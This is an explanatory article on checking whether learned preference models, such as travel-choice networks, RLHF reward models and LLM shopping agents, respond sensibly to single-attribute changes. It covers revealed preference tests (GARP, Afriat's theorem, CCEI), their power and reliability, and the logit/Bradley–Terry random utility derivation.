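# Testing whether learned preference models respond sensibly when one attribute changes

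## What counts as a sensible response when one attribute changes

A learned preference model is fitted to data and outputs a choice, a choice probability or a score that ranks options. Transport planners use such models to forecast how many commuters will still drive if a toll goes up. AI developers use them to score a chatbot's answers during training, and some people now let a language model do their shopping. They all rely on the output moving the right way when an attribute of an option changes. A one-attribute test checks this by changing a single attribute, such as a price, holding everything else fixed, and recording how the output moves.

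The test is usually easy to run, but the result is harder to judge, because a "sensible" response can mean several things and economists developed most of the available standards for people rather than software.

### Three kinds of model

Models that predict human choices take a table of attributes and return a probability for each option. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, trained neural networks on travel surveys from Chicago and London. For each Chicago trip, the network received the travel time by each mode, the cost by car and by train, and facts about the traveler such as age and the number of cars in the household. It returned three probabilities: one for driving, one for taking the train, and one for walking or cycling. To test such a model, one raises the driving cost, leaves the other attributes unchanged, and records the new probabilities.

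A reward model takes the text of a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, its score. Developers fit the model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. For this procedure, *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability that a person picks answer 1 over answer 2 as σ(f(x₁) − f(x₂)), where f is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

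Changing one attribute of an answer means editing its text. *DynaCF* (2026) measures the score margin between a preferred and a rejected answer, neutralizes the preferred answer's formatting, wordiness or tone, and measures the margin again. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.6, and removing the preferred answer's bullet points lowers its score to 1.4. The margin falls from 0.5 to −0.2 and the ranking flips, although the content is the same. Rewriting a text to change one feature can also change others, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges about its own edited answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial attribute. It inserts small blue diamonds into an answer and then deletes them, so the two versions differ only in the diamonds.

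Language models can choose among options described to them. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave twelve models a standard and a premium version of products such as a chef's knife. They kept the descriptions fixed and multiplied the premium price by each of ten factors between one and two. Some language models also act as agents, meaning they operate software instead of only answering. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) let 17 models browse a test shopping site with two product pages open and recorded which product they put in the cart.

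### A worked example

Economists use a number called utility to describe how attractive an option is to someone. Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, splits utility into a systematic part, V, which depends on measured attributes, and a random part, which stands for everything unmeasured that matters to the person. Because of the random part, the model can only give the probability that the person chooses an option.

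Take a commuter whose systematic utility for any trip is

V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.3 × dollars.

A car trip takes 20 minutes and costs $6, so its utility is −1.0 − 1.8 = −2.8. The train takes 40 minutes and costs $3, which gives −2.0 − 0.9 = −2.9. In the logit, the most common model of this type, the probability depends only on the difference between the two:

P(car) = 1/(1 + e^(−(V_car − V_train))) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.525.

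If the cost of the car trip rises to $8 and nothing else changes, the car's utility falls to −3.4, the utility difference becomes −0.5, and P(car) drops to 0.378. The response in this one-attribute test is a fall of 14.7 percentage points.

Points are awkward to compare across goods, so economists usually report an elasticity: the percentage change in demand for a one percent change in price. In the logit, the slope of P(car) with respect to the car's cost is β × P × (1 − P), where β = −0.3 is the coefficient on dollars. Multiplying the slope by cost and dividing by P gives

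elasticity = β × cost × (1 − P) = −0.3 × 6 × 0.475 ≈ −0.86.

A one percent rise in the car's cost therefore cuts the probability of driving by about 0.86 percent. At $8, the same formula gives an elasticity of −1.49, so the elasticity changes with the price even when the commuter's tastes stay the same.

The two coefficients also imply a value of time. Each extra minute lowers the commuter's utility by 0.05 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.3, so a minute is worth 0.05/0.3 dollars, or about 17 cents, and an hour is worth $10. Doubling both coefficients leaves that value unchanged but makes the commuter much more sensitive to changes in time or price. P(car) would then fall from 0.550 at $6 to 0.269 at $8, with an elasticity of −1.62 at $6. The question of how large the response is therefore covers both the rate at which the model trades money for time and how sharply choices follow utility.

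### What to ask of a response

At a minimum, the response should have the right sign. When driving gets more expensive, the probability of driving should fall, and it should fall across the whole range of prices (monotonicity). Checking two prices is not enough, because the probability can be lower at $8 than at $6 but still peak at $7.

A response can have the correct sign but an implausible size. Small reports a model that researchers fitted to 771 San Francisco Bay Area commuters in the 1970s, in which time inside the vehicle was worth 49 percent of the after-tax wage and time spent walking, waiting and transferring was worth 129 percent. At those rates, someone who takes home $20 an hour would value time in the vehicle at about $10 an hour. An estimate of $200 an hour from a network for the same person would be very hard to justify. Some small responses are reasonable, however. In TFResource's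 *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a course chapter, raising the utility of driving alone in equal steps of 1.5 moves its probability from 0.06 to 0.21, 0.55, 0.84 and 0.96. The probability changes little near 0 or 1, so a tester who looks only there will wrongly conclude that price has no effect.

When the car's probability falls, the probabilities of the other options must rise by the same total. With only two options, the train necessarily gains all 14.7 points, so a test of substitution needs at least three. If driving becomes more expensive on a fifteen-mile commute, one would expect most of the people who stop driving to take the train and hardly any to walk. The plain logit cannot produce this pattern because, as Small points out, a change in one option's utility changes the probabilities of all the others by the same percentage.

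The output should also stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, and change when a relevant one does. Both requirements are necessary, because a model that always gives the same output would meet the first. In the experiment of Cherep and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, failed both. Being viewed first raised a product's chance of selection by 89 percentage points, while being cheaper had no detectable effect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* applies both requirements in training, using some answer pairs that differ mainly in one attribute that should matter and others labeled "tie". Deciding which attributes are relevant takes judgment and can depend on the prompt, since detail that improves an answer to one prompt can be worthless in an answer to another.

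### Why accuracy does not guarantee any of this

Modelers normally judge a predictor by how well it forecasts choices it has not seen. Doing well on this test does not guarantee that the predictor responds sensibly to a change in price, as the following small example shows.

Suppose the same commuter chooses between taxi routes, and every taxi in the data charges 30 cents a minute. A 20-minute route costs $6 and a 30-minute route costs $9. Because time and fare always rise together, each extra minute lowers utility by 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.14. Any pair of time and fare coefficients that gives the same total fits the data equally well, including pairs in which a higher fare raises utility.

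| | True coefficients | Rival coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Per minute | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Per dollar | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| P(route A) at the metered fares | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(route A) after a $2 surcharge on A alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |

No amount of metered data can distinguish the rival model from the true one, because both forecast every ordinary trip equally well, even though the rival gets the sign of the price response wrong. Economists call this a failure of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives. Real attributes are seldom perfectly correlated, but a flexible neural network has far more than two coefficients, which gives it more ways to fit the same data with a wrong price response.

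In the Chicago data, Feng and colleagues found that the more accurate model responded less sensibly to cost. Their standard network predicted 72.9 percent of held-out choices correctly, against 71.8 percent for a logit. They also measured strong behavioral regularity, the share of cases in which the probability of an option falls measurably when that option's cost rises. It was 0.888 for the network and 0.998 for the logit, so in roughly one case in nine the network's predicted demand was flat or rose with cost.

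A larger and more disputed example comes from grocery sales. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, analyzed an experiment in which a Midwestern chain set 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores. The average elasticity from the random prices was −0.34. Ordinary sales data from 34 other stores over the same period gave −1.97. The researchers suspect that ordinary prices change for reasons connected with demand. A store may discount a product in the season when shoppers are most responsive, for example. A model trained on such records could forecast sales well as long as managers kept setting prices the same way, but still overstate the effect of a price change alone by a factor of nearly six.

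The exact size of the gap is open to doubt. Two reviewers commented on the study in The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, an evaluation page that uses the paper's later, softer title. Lars Roemheld finds an elasticity of −0.34 implausible. At that elasticity, a 20 percent price rise would reduce unit sales by about 7 percent and raise revenue by some 12 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's net margins of 2 to 3 percent. The other reviewer, who is anonymous, objects that the experiment changed the price levels at which the researchers measured elasticity. The commuter example above shows how this could matter, since the elasticity there is −0.86 at one price and −1.49 at another, but the reviewer doubts that it explains the whole difference. Neither objection shows that a model that forecasts well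 also responds correctly to price.

It helps to have data in which the attributes vary separately, either from a randomized experiment or from a survey in which the researcher makes up the options. Small notes that such surveys give control over the correlations between attributes, but that it is still unclear how well answers about hypothetical trips match what people really do. A one-attribute test of the fitted model can't replace such data. It will reveal a wrong sign, but the tester still needs outside evidence to know how large the response should have been.

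### Three standards

People sometimes disagree about whether a response is sensible because they are applying different standards. One standard is matching people, meaning that the output should change as human choices do. This is the obvious standard for a model that forecasts commuters' choices or stands in for survey respondents. Another is internal consistency, meaning that all of a model's choices could come from one stable ranking of the options. Economists test this with a condition known as GARP, and it requires no human data. For a model that acts on somebody's behalf, the natural standard is serving the user. De Peuter and colleagues stress that this differs from matching people, because the choices we observe can be a distorted record of preferences we can't observe.

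The language models Sun and colleagues tested did better on consistency than on matching people. In all ten models whose raw scores they could read, a higher price made the model less likely to choose the premium product and higher quality made it more likely to, which is a modest form of consistency. Across these models, doubling the price ratio cut premium choices by 15 points on average. According to the theory they were testing, people who think of a purchase as a treat become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and framing showed both shifts.

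Serving the user is also complicated because no single elasticity is correct for every user. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) added the sentence "The user is price sensitive" to the instructions, and the price coefficient of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 moved from −2.575 to −6.206. That user wants a stronger reaction to price, while a user who cares mainly about quality would want a weaker one. The added sentence does not specify how price sensitive the user is, so we can't tell whether 2.4 times is the right amount.

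The three standards can conflict over a single price. Chicago Booth's *Yours for Only $19.99* describes an experiment by the marketing researchers Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester, who offered the same item of women's clothing at $44, $49 and $54 in different versions of a mail-order catalog. Demand was almost identical at $44 and $54, and significantly higher at $49. *Effects of $9 Price Endings on Retail Sales* (Anderson and Simester, 2003) reports that a $9 ending raised demand in all three of their field experiments. Strulov-Shlain (2023) discusses the habit of reading only the first digit of a price as a leading explanation for prices that end in 99. That habit doesn't seem to explain the catalog results, because it would make $44 and $49 sell about equally well and $54 sell worse.

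A model that predicts human choices should reproduce the bump in purchases at $49, although a consistent chooser should not show one. Someone who would buy the garment at $49 but refuse it at $44 prefers paying $49 for it to going without, and prefers going without to paying $44. That person would therefore rather pay $49 for the garment than $44. Each customer saw only one version of the catalog, so nobody was observed making both choices, but if the groups of customers were alike, some customers must have these preferences.

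Anderson's explanation is that customers know little about going prices and take the 9 as a sign of a discount, which is a reasonable inference if stores tend to use such endings on good deals. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger for new items, which customers knew least about. If Anderson is right, the $5 rise changed both the price and what buyers believed about it. A shopping agent that can compare prices across stores has much less need of this hint. If it buys an item at $49 that it would have passed over at $44, it has copied its user's shortcut at the user's expense.

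## Revealed preference tests from Samuelson to Varian, and how violations are scored

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to judge a buyer's consistency from purchases alone. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable has shown that they consider the first at least as good. If a later purchase shows that they consider the other bundle better, no single ranking can explain both purchases.

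Each observation in such a test pairs a set of prices with the bundle the buyer chose at those prices, so the buyer chose x¹ at prices p¹, x² at prices p², and so on. The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x. If x² would have cost no more than x¹ at prices p¹, then x¹ is revealed preferred to x², written x¹ R x². If x² would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, written x¹ P x², because the buyer could have bought x² and a little more but still chose x¹.

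### From the weak axiom to GARP

Samuelson's weak axiom forbids a buyer to reveal x¹ preferred to x² in one purchase and x² preferred to x¹ in another. The rule compares purchases two at a time, and a buyer can obey it and still go round in a circle. Take someone with $2 to spend on each of three days:

| Price per kilo of apples, beans, carrots | Purchase | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $2, $1, $3 | 1 kg of apples | 1 kg of beans |
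| $3, $2, $1 | 1 kg of beans | 1 kg of carrots |
| $1, $3, $2 | 1 kg of carrots | 1 kg of apples |

No two of these purchases contradict each other, since on each day the third item was too expensive. Together, though, they imply that the buyer prefers apples to beans, beans to carrots and carrots to apples. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out such circles of any length. Checking for longer circles matters only with three or more goods, because with two goods it is enough to check pairs of purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

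The strong axiom is a little too strict, because it leaves no room for indifference. A buyer who likes two equally expensive bundles equally well, and takes one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, violates it. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) allows such ties. It requires that there be no chain

x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ with xᴷ P x¹,

so a circle counts as a violation only if at least one step in it is strict.

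Sydney Afriat used a condition equivalent to GARP in 1967. Varian gave it that name in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), which showed how to test purchase data for utility maximization without assuming any formula for the utility function. The tester computes what every bundle would have cost at every set of prices, marks each pair where R holds, extends the marks along chains, and looks for a pair where x R y through some chain but y P x directly. Fifty purchases need a table of 2,500 costs, which a computer can handle easily.

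### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that anyone who maximizes a utility function, and always prefers more to less, satisfies GARP. Following a circle of preferences with one strict step would make a bundle's utility greater than itself. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. For any finite set of purchases, these statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each per purchase, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
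3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one the buyer could afford.

The inequalities in the second statement are the Afriat inequalities. One can read uᵗ as the utility of purchase t and λᵗ as the utility of an extra dollar at the time of that purchase. The utility of bundle s can then exceed that of bundle t by at most λᵗ times the extra cost of s at t's prices.

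The proof also supplies the utility function. Suppose a buyer with $10 chooses (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 14 at the other prices, so neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle, and u = 0 and λ = 1 for both purchases satisfy the inequalities. Afriat's construction then gives

U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 10.

At prices (1, 2), every affordable bundle has a + 2b ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 0, and (6, 2) reaches exactly 0. The same argument works for the other purchase. We need not assume that the buyer has this particular function in mind, since many others would fit the same two purchases.

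The test is so useful because the theorem is an "if and only if" result. Once a model's choices pass, no other test of the same choices can reject utility maximization, whereas passing an ordinary rationality check leaves open whether a better check would have failed. Even requiring the utility function to be concave adds nothing that finite purchase data could refute. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes theorems of this type as a basis for evaluating AI systems, partly because passing rules out rejection by any other test of the same choices.

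That guarantee applies only to the choices already made, and the utility function it guarantees need not be sensible. A shopping agent that spent every grocery budget entirely on chewing gum would satisfy GARP. Andrews therefore recommends using coherence checks alongside other tests.

When a model picks one whole item from a page, a GARP violation doesn't necessarily mean it failed to maximize utility. Suppose a shopper with $3 buys item A for $3 when B costs $2, and later buys B for $3 when A costs $2. These choices violate GARP, but Dziewulski and colleagues point out that someone who likes A and B equally, and can buy only whole items, is maximizing utility both times. The choices look foolish because the shopper could have saved a dollar. If that dollar could have been spent on something divisible that also brings utility, the choices would no longer maximize utility. So before counting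 such choices against a model, the tester should make clear that money saved is worth having.

### One violation in full

Now take a buyer who chooses (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1).

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1, 2) | 10, bought | 8 |
| At prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10, bought |

Each time, the buyer paid 10 and turned down the other bundle, which cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, so the choices violate GARP. The Afriat inequalities also have no solution. They require u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ², and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

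GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so economists have devised scores for how badly data violate it. Afriat proposed the most popular one, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), in 1973. Every budget is multiplied by a common factor e before it is used to work out what the buyer turned down, and the CCEI is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears (strictly, the upper limit of such values). With e = 0.9, each budget of 10 counts as 9, which is still more than the rejected bundle's cost of 8. With e = 0.8, each budget counts as 8, so neither preference is strict any more and the CCEI is 0.8.

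The money pump index measures the share of a buyer's spending that a trader could extract. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 at prices (1, 2), holds it until prices are (2, 1), and sells it to the buyer for 10. Buying (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and selling it at prices (1, 2) earns another 2. In total, the trader extracts 4 of the 20 the buyer spends, so the index is 0.2. For a longer cycle, the index is the sum of pᵗ·(xᵗ − xᵗ⁺¹) around the cycle divided by total spending.

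The Houtman–Maks index counts purchases rather than money. It is the largest share of the purchases that satisfies GARP on its own, which here is one of the two, or 0.5.

### What GARP allows when one price rises

The violation in the worked example required two prices to change at once. A one-attribute test changes only one price and keeps the budget fixed, which makes a big difference.

Suppose the price of a good rises by d while the budget m and all other prices stay fixed, and the buyer always spends the whole budget. Call the purchase before the rise x, including x₁ units of the good, and the purchase after it x′, including x′₁ units. Everything affordable after the rise was also affordable before it. At the old prices x′ would have cost m − d·x′₁, so x is revealed preferred to x′ whatever the buyer does. At the new prices x would cost m + d·x₁, which is more than m unless x₁ = 0. The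 later purchase can therefore contradict the earlier one only if the buyer bought none of the good before the rise and some after it. The same holds when the good's price is varied over any number of values.

Everything else passes GARP, including a buyer who takes one unit at $1, five at $2 and three at $3, although hardly anyone would call that a sensible demand curve. A Giffen good is one that people buy more of when its price rises, and there is a plausible explanation for this behavior. Suppose a poor household has $20 a week and buys 8 loaves of bread at $1 each and 3 kilos of meat at $4 a kilo. If bread rises to $2, the same basket would cost $28, so the household switches to 9 loaves and half a kilo of meat. It buys more bread because the price rise has made it poorer and bread is still the cheapest way to eat.

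Utility maximization does restrict the response once the tester removes this loss of income. Give the household an extra $8, so that it can still afford the old basket x at the new prices p′. Whatever it buys now, x′, is revealed preferred to x. GARP then forbids x to be strictly revealed preferred to x′, so x′ must cost at least as much as x at the old prices p. Putting the two facts together,

p′·(x′ − x) = 0 and p·(x′ − x) ≥ 0, so (p′ − p)·(x′ − x) ≤ 0.

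When only the price of bread has risen, this means that the household buys no more bread than before, which is the income-compensated law of demand. If the household bought nine loaves, it would have $10 left for 2.5 kilos of meat. That basket would have cost $19 at the old prices, less than the $20 basket it chose then, so the two choices together would violate GARP.

The plain law of demand, with no compensation, needs another assumption. The usual one is quasilinear utility: the value v(x) of the goods plus the money left over, with each dollar worth the same however many remain. The buyer then maximizes v(x) − p·x. Since x was the best choice at prices p and x′ at prices p′,

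v(x) − p·x ≥ v(x′) − p·x′ and v(x′) − p′·x′ ≥ v(x) − p′·x.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the v terms gives (p′ − p)·(x′ − x) ≤ 0 again, this time without adjusting income. In the Afriat inequalities, the assumption means that every λ has the same value. It rules out the bread-buying household, which bought one more loaf when the price rose by a dollar.

The commuter in the previous section had quasilinear utility, because each dollar of travel cost lowered it by 0.3 regardless of income. This is a reasonable approximation for a train fare or a chef's knife, since a few dollars hardly change how well off the buyer is, but not for rent or for staple food in a poor household. A wrong sign in a price test is therefore good evidence of a fault in a model of small purchases, but this inference requires the quasilinear assumption as well as consistency.

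A buyer can also pass every price test and still fail GARP. In the worked violation, the buyer spent 20 percent of the budget on the first good on one day and 80 percent on the other. Someone who spends fixed shares always buys less of a good when its price rises, so a price test on either day would give the right sign. The violation occurred because the shares changed between the days. A tester can detect that only with budgets that cross, meaning each contains some bundles the other doesn't.

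### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Researchers often take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the buyer wasted 20 percent of their income. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) describes the index as the share of wealth that must be given up to make an agent rational. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) finds at least 70 empirical papers that use the score, and objects to interpreting it as waste. Waste implies that the buyer could have achieved the same thing for less, but Echenique argues that this thing can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices of a buyer who violates GARP.

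It doesn't work for the goods themselves either. In one of his examples, a buyer spends 1 on each of two bundles, which would have cost 0.8 and 0.5 at each other's prices. The CCEI is 0.8. The buyer could have had both bundles for 1.3 instead of 2 by buying each on the other's date, a saving of 35 percent. The money pump index measures this saving. The CCEI doesn't, because it reflects only the weakest step in the cycle, and breaking that step is enough to break the cycle.

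Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the score by giving it an exact meaning, which they see no difficulty in interpreting. With a CCEI of 0.8, there is a utility function under which the buyer could never have saved materially more than 20 percent of a purchase's cost while reaching the same utility. Under any well-behaved utility function, there is at least one purchase where the buyer could have saved almost 20 percent. Echenique, who had read an earlier version of their note, recommends that other researchers adopt its wording. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics. It is wrong to describe the 20 percent as wasted income, because it is a bound on the worst purchase, and the buyer may have made all the others perfectly efficiently. Dziewulski (2020) interprets the score more psychologically, as a measure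 of how different two bundles must be before the buyer can tell them apart.

Echenique's other complaint seems harder to answer. Researchers use the CCEI to rank people, and it can rank them badly. He imagines two buyers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. At the prices in the example, both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index separates them because dropping one of Alice's ten purchases makes the rest consistent, whereas five of Bob's must be dropped.

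Switching to another index doesn't always help, however. In an example with four goods, Echenique moves a buyer's two sets of tastes about 40 percent further apart on his measure of distance, and the CCEI rises from roughly 0.42 to 0.50, so the buyer looks more rational when their tastes are less stable. Echenique notes that the problem also affects the money pump index.

A smaller technical fault of the CCEI is that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose someone buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), turning down (6, 0), which was cheaper, and then buys (6, 0) at prices (1, 1), where both bundles cost 6. GARP fails, but shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the tie and therefore the cycle. Andrews proves that this mismatch between the CCEI and GARP has probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the buyer spends the whole budget. That result doesn't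 cover tests with round prices and quantities. The money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when the chosen bundle changes only slightly, which makes it awkward as a training penalty.

### Does the score measure anything stable?

If consistency is a trait of the chooser, a person should score about the same when tested twice. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) checked this in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total, in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and counted 0.75 or more as good. Across tasks and datasets, reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.63 for the CCEI and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the Houtman–Maks index.

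How the choices were presented also mattered. In the paper's own experiments, participants divided money between themselves and their best friend, using a diagram, a slider or a list of bundles. Coefficients comparing the same person's CCEI across the three displays ranged from 0.07 to 0.41.

Careless mistakes don't appear to explain the low reliability, because letting participants revise some of their choices did not raise it. Nitsch and colleagues think it more likely that most participants scored high, which left little real variation between people to detect. The population average predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's own previous score did.

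A smaller result in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* suggests that outliers are a further cause. The correlation between two measurements was −0.03 for the CCEI and 0.02 for the money pump index, but 0.30 for the Houtman–Maks index, which a single terrible choice can't lower by much. This is only suggestive, because the Houtman–Maks index had no clear advantage in the larger collection of datasets. These findings undermine rankings of individuals much more than the claim that a group is consistent on the whole. A ranking based on small differences in CCEI deserves little trust unless someone has repeated the measurement.

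### Would a random buyer have failed?

A high score is impressive only if a poor chooser would have scored low. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random along their budget lines, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars turned the idea into a benchmark by simulating many such consumers and calculating the share that violate GARP. That share is the test's power against random choice.

The two budget lines in the worked violation cross at (10/3, 10/3). A purchase at prices (1, 2) is affordable at the other prices only if it includes at most 10/3 units of the first good. A buyer who picks a quantity uniformly at random from 0 to 10 units does this one time in three. The same holds for the other purchase with the goods reversed. GARP fails when both happen, so the power is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Random buyers therefore pass this test eight times out of nine, and their average CCEI, counting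 passes and failures, is about 0.98.

In a better design, the random buyer scores much lower. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports an average CCEI of 0.60 for 25,000 simulated random choosers. A score of 0.95 would be strong evidence of consistency in that experiment but worthless as evidence with the two budgets above. Hal Varian once suggested 0.95 as a threshold "for sentimental reasons" and, according to Echenique, admitted there was no real basis for it.

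A price sweep with a fixed budget gives the test the least power of all. GARP can fail there only if the buyer takes exactly none of the good at a lower price. A uniformly random buyer does this with probability zero, so the test has zero power against random choice. A GARP pass on such data is not worth reporting.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success accounts for a test's difficulty by subtracting the share of all possible behavior that the theory allows from the share of observed choosers who pass. If everyone passes the two-budget test, the score is 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. A theory that allows everything scores 0 because everyone passes it. In the first experiment of Nitsch and colleagues, with 20 rounds, 91.8 percent of simulated choosers violated GARP, so a perfect pass rate would have scored about 0.92. With 40 rounds, more than 99.9 percent violated it. Nitsch and colleagues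 simulated choosers by drawing from participants' real choices, which is more realistic than spreading choices evenly along the budget line.

Random choice is still an odd benchmark, since few faulty choosers choose at random. A test can have high power against random choice and none against the fault that matters. Echenique shows this with a buyer who spends 98 percent of the budget on the second of three goods in the first period and 98 percent on the third good in the second period. In one pair of budgets, the third good is cheap in the first period and the second good is cheap in the second, and the buyer's CCEI is about 0.2. In another pair, the first good is the cheap one in the second period, and the same buyer passes GARP. By symmetry, random choosers violate GARP equally often in both pairs, so the Bronars benchmark gives both designs the same power even though only the first detects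 this buyer's fault.

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases are enough to test whether a buyer is rational, without specifying a particular alternative to rational behavior. They compare ten consistent grocery trips to a ten-question multiple-choice exam that a student might pass by guessing. They assume that the tester draws budgets at random and that a small change in prices never moves the buyer's choices by more than a known multiple of that change. Any function that fits enough purchases must then lie close to the buyer's true behavior everywhere. If that behavior is further than some distance ε from every rational demand function, a large enough set of purchases will probably violate GARP.

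The number of purchases that guarantees this can be very large. Ignoring logarithmic terms, it grows like (1/ε)^(ℓ + 3), where ℓ is the number of goods, so halving ε multiplies it by 32 with two goods and by 256 with five. These are upper bounds, so fewer purchases may be enough in practice, and Gauthier and colleagues stress that they are proving what is possible, not offering a ready procedure. The limit on how fast choices can change is also hard to know, and a buyer who reacts sharply to a price ending in 9 could well exceed it.

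Still, the obvious remedy is to use more budgets, which is easier with a model than with people, who may tire. In the second experiment of Nitsch and colleagues, the number of participants who called themselves very fatigued rose from 10 to 29 of 148 between the first measurement and the second. Andrews points out that budget problems for a language model can be generated easily and in large numbers. But GARP needs a definite choice from each budget, and many learned preference models return only a probability for each option.

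## Random utility: what consistent choice implies for choice probabilities

Suppose a model gives the commuter from the earlier example a 52.5 percent probability of driving. Choices drawn from that model will be the car on some mornings and the train on others, even when prices are identical. GARP doesn't describe this pattern well. If the commuter strictly prefers one option, about half the choices are mistakes. If the commuter is indifferent, a one-cent toll should make them take the train every morning, but in the model it changes the probability of driving by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Probabilistic choice therefore needs axioms about the probabilities themselves.

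The randomness can be understood in two ways. According to the Nobel Prize committee's paper (2000) on Daniel McFadden, who shared that year's economics prize, psychologists such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce regarded individual choice as inherently random. McFadden instead assumed that each person makes a definite choice and that the analyst lacks information about the person. The same formulas can be used under either view.

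### Luce's choice axiom

Write P(a, A) for the probability of choosing option a from menu A. Luce's axiom of 1959 concerns any smaller menu B that lies within A and contains a:

P(a, A) = P(a, B) × P(B, A),

where P(B, A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. Suppose 50 percent of commuters drive, 30 percent take the bus and 20 percent take the train. Half of them use public transport, so the axiom implies that if the city banned cars, the bus would get 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent and the train 40 percent. The odds of bus against train are 3 to 2 with or without the car, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

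When every choice probability is positive, Luce's choice axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive weight and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on the menu. Luce's original result requires choices from every possible menu, which few experiments can collect. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* extends the result to any collection of menus.

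### From random utility to the softmax

*Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) traces random utility models to H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, who published around 1960. In these models, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser takes whichever option has the highest utility at the time. Only the order of the utilities matters, so the model is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random and choosing the highest-ranked option on the menu. Three options have six possible rankings, and ten have about 3.6 million.

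The utility of option i is Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ. McFadden's logit, published in 1974, adds the assumption that each noise term εᵢ independently follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). TFResource explains that this distribution closely approximates the normal distribution but leads to a closed-form formula.

To derive the formula, hold the noise of option i at some value x. Option i beats option j if εⱼ is below x + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, which has probability exp(−e^(−x) × e^(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)). Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that i beats all its rivals is the product of these expressions. Multiplying that product by the Gumbel density at x, which is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), gives

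e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) S), where S = Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ − Vᵢ).

The sum includes option i itself, whose term equals 1 and comes from the density. The last step is to integrate over all values of x. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into ∫₀^∞ e^(−tS) dt = 1/S, so

Pᵢ = e^(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ).

This is the softmax, and it is also Luce's rule with weights e^V.

The standard Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28. A dollar is worth 0.3 units of utility to the commuter, so the unmeasured part of each option's utility has a standard deviation of about $4.30. Doubling both of the commuter's coefficients, as in the earlier example, has the same effect on the choice probabilities as halving this noise. Language models use the same formula to choose their next word, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that their "temperature" setting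 corresponds to the size of the noise.

With two options, the softmax reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−(V₁ − V₂))), the formula already used for the commuter. Reward models use the same formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, with scores in place of utilities. Developers who use it therefore assume that people choose as if each answer had a fixed utility plus independent Gumbel noise.

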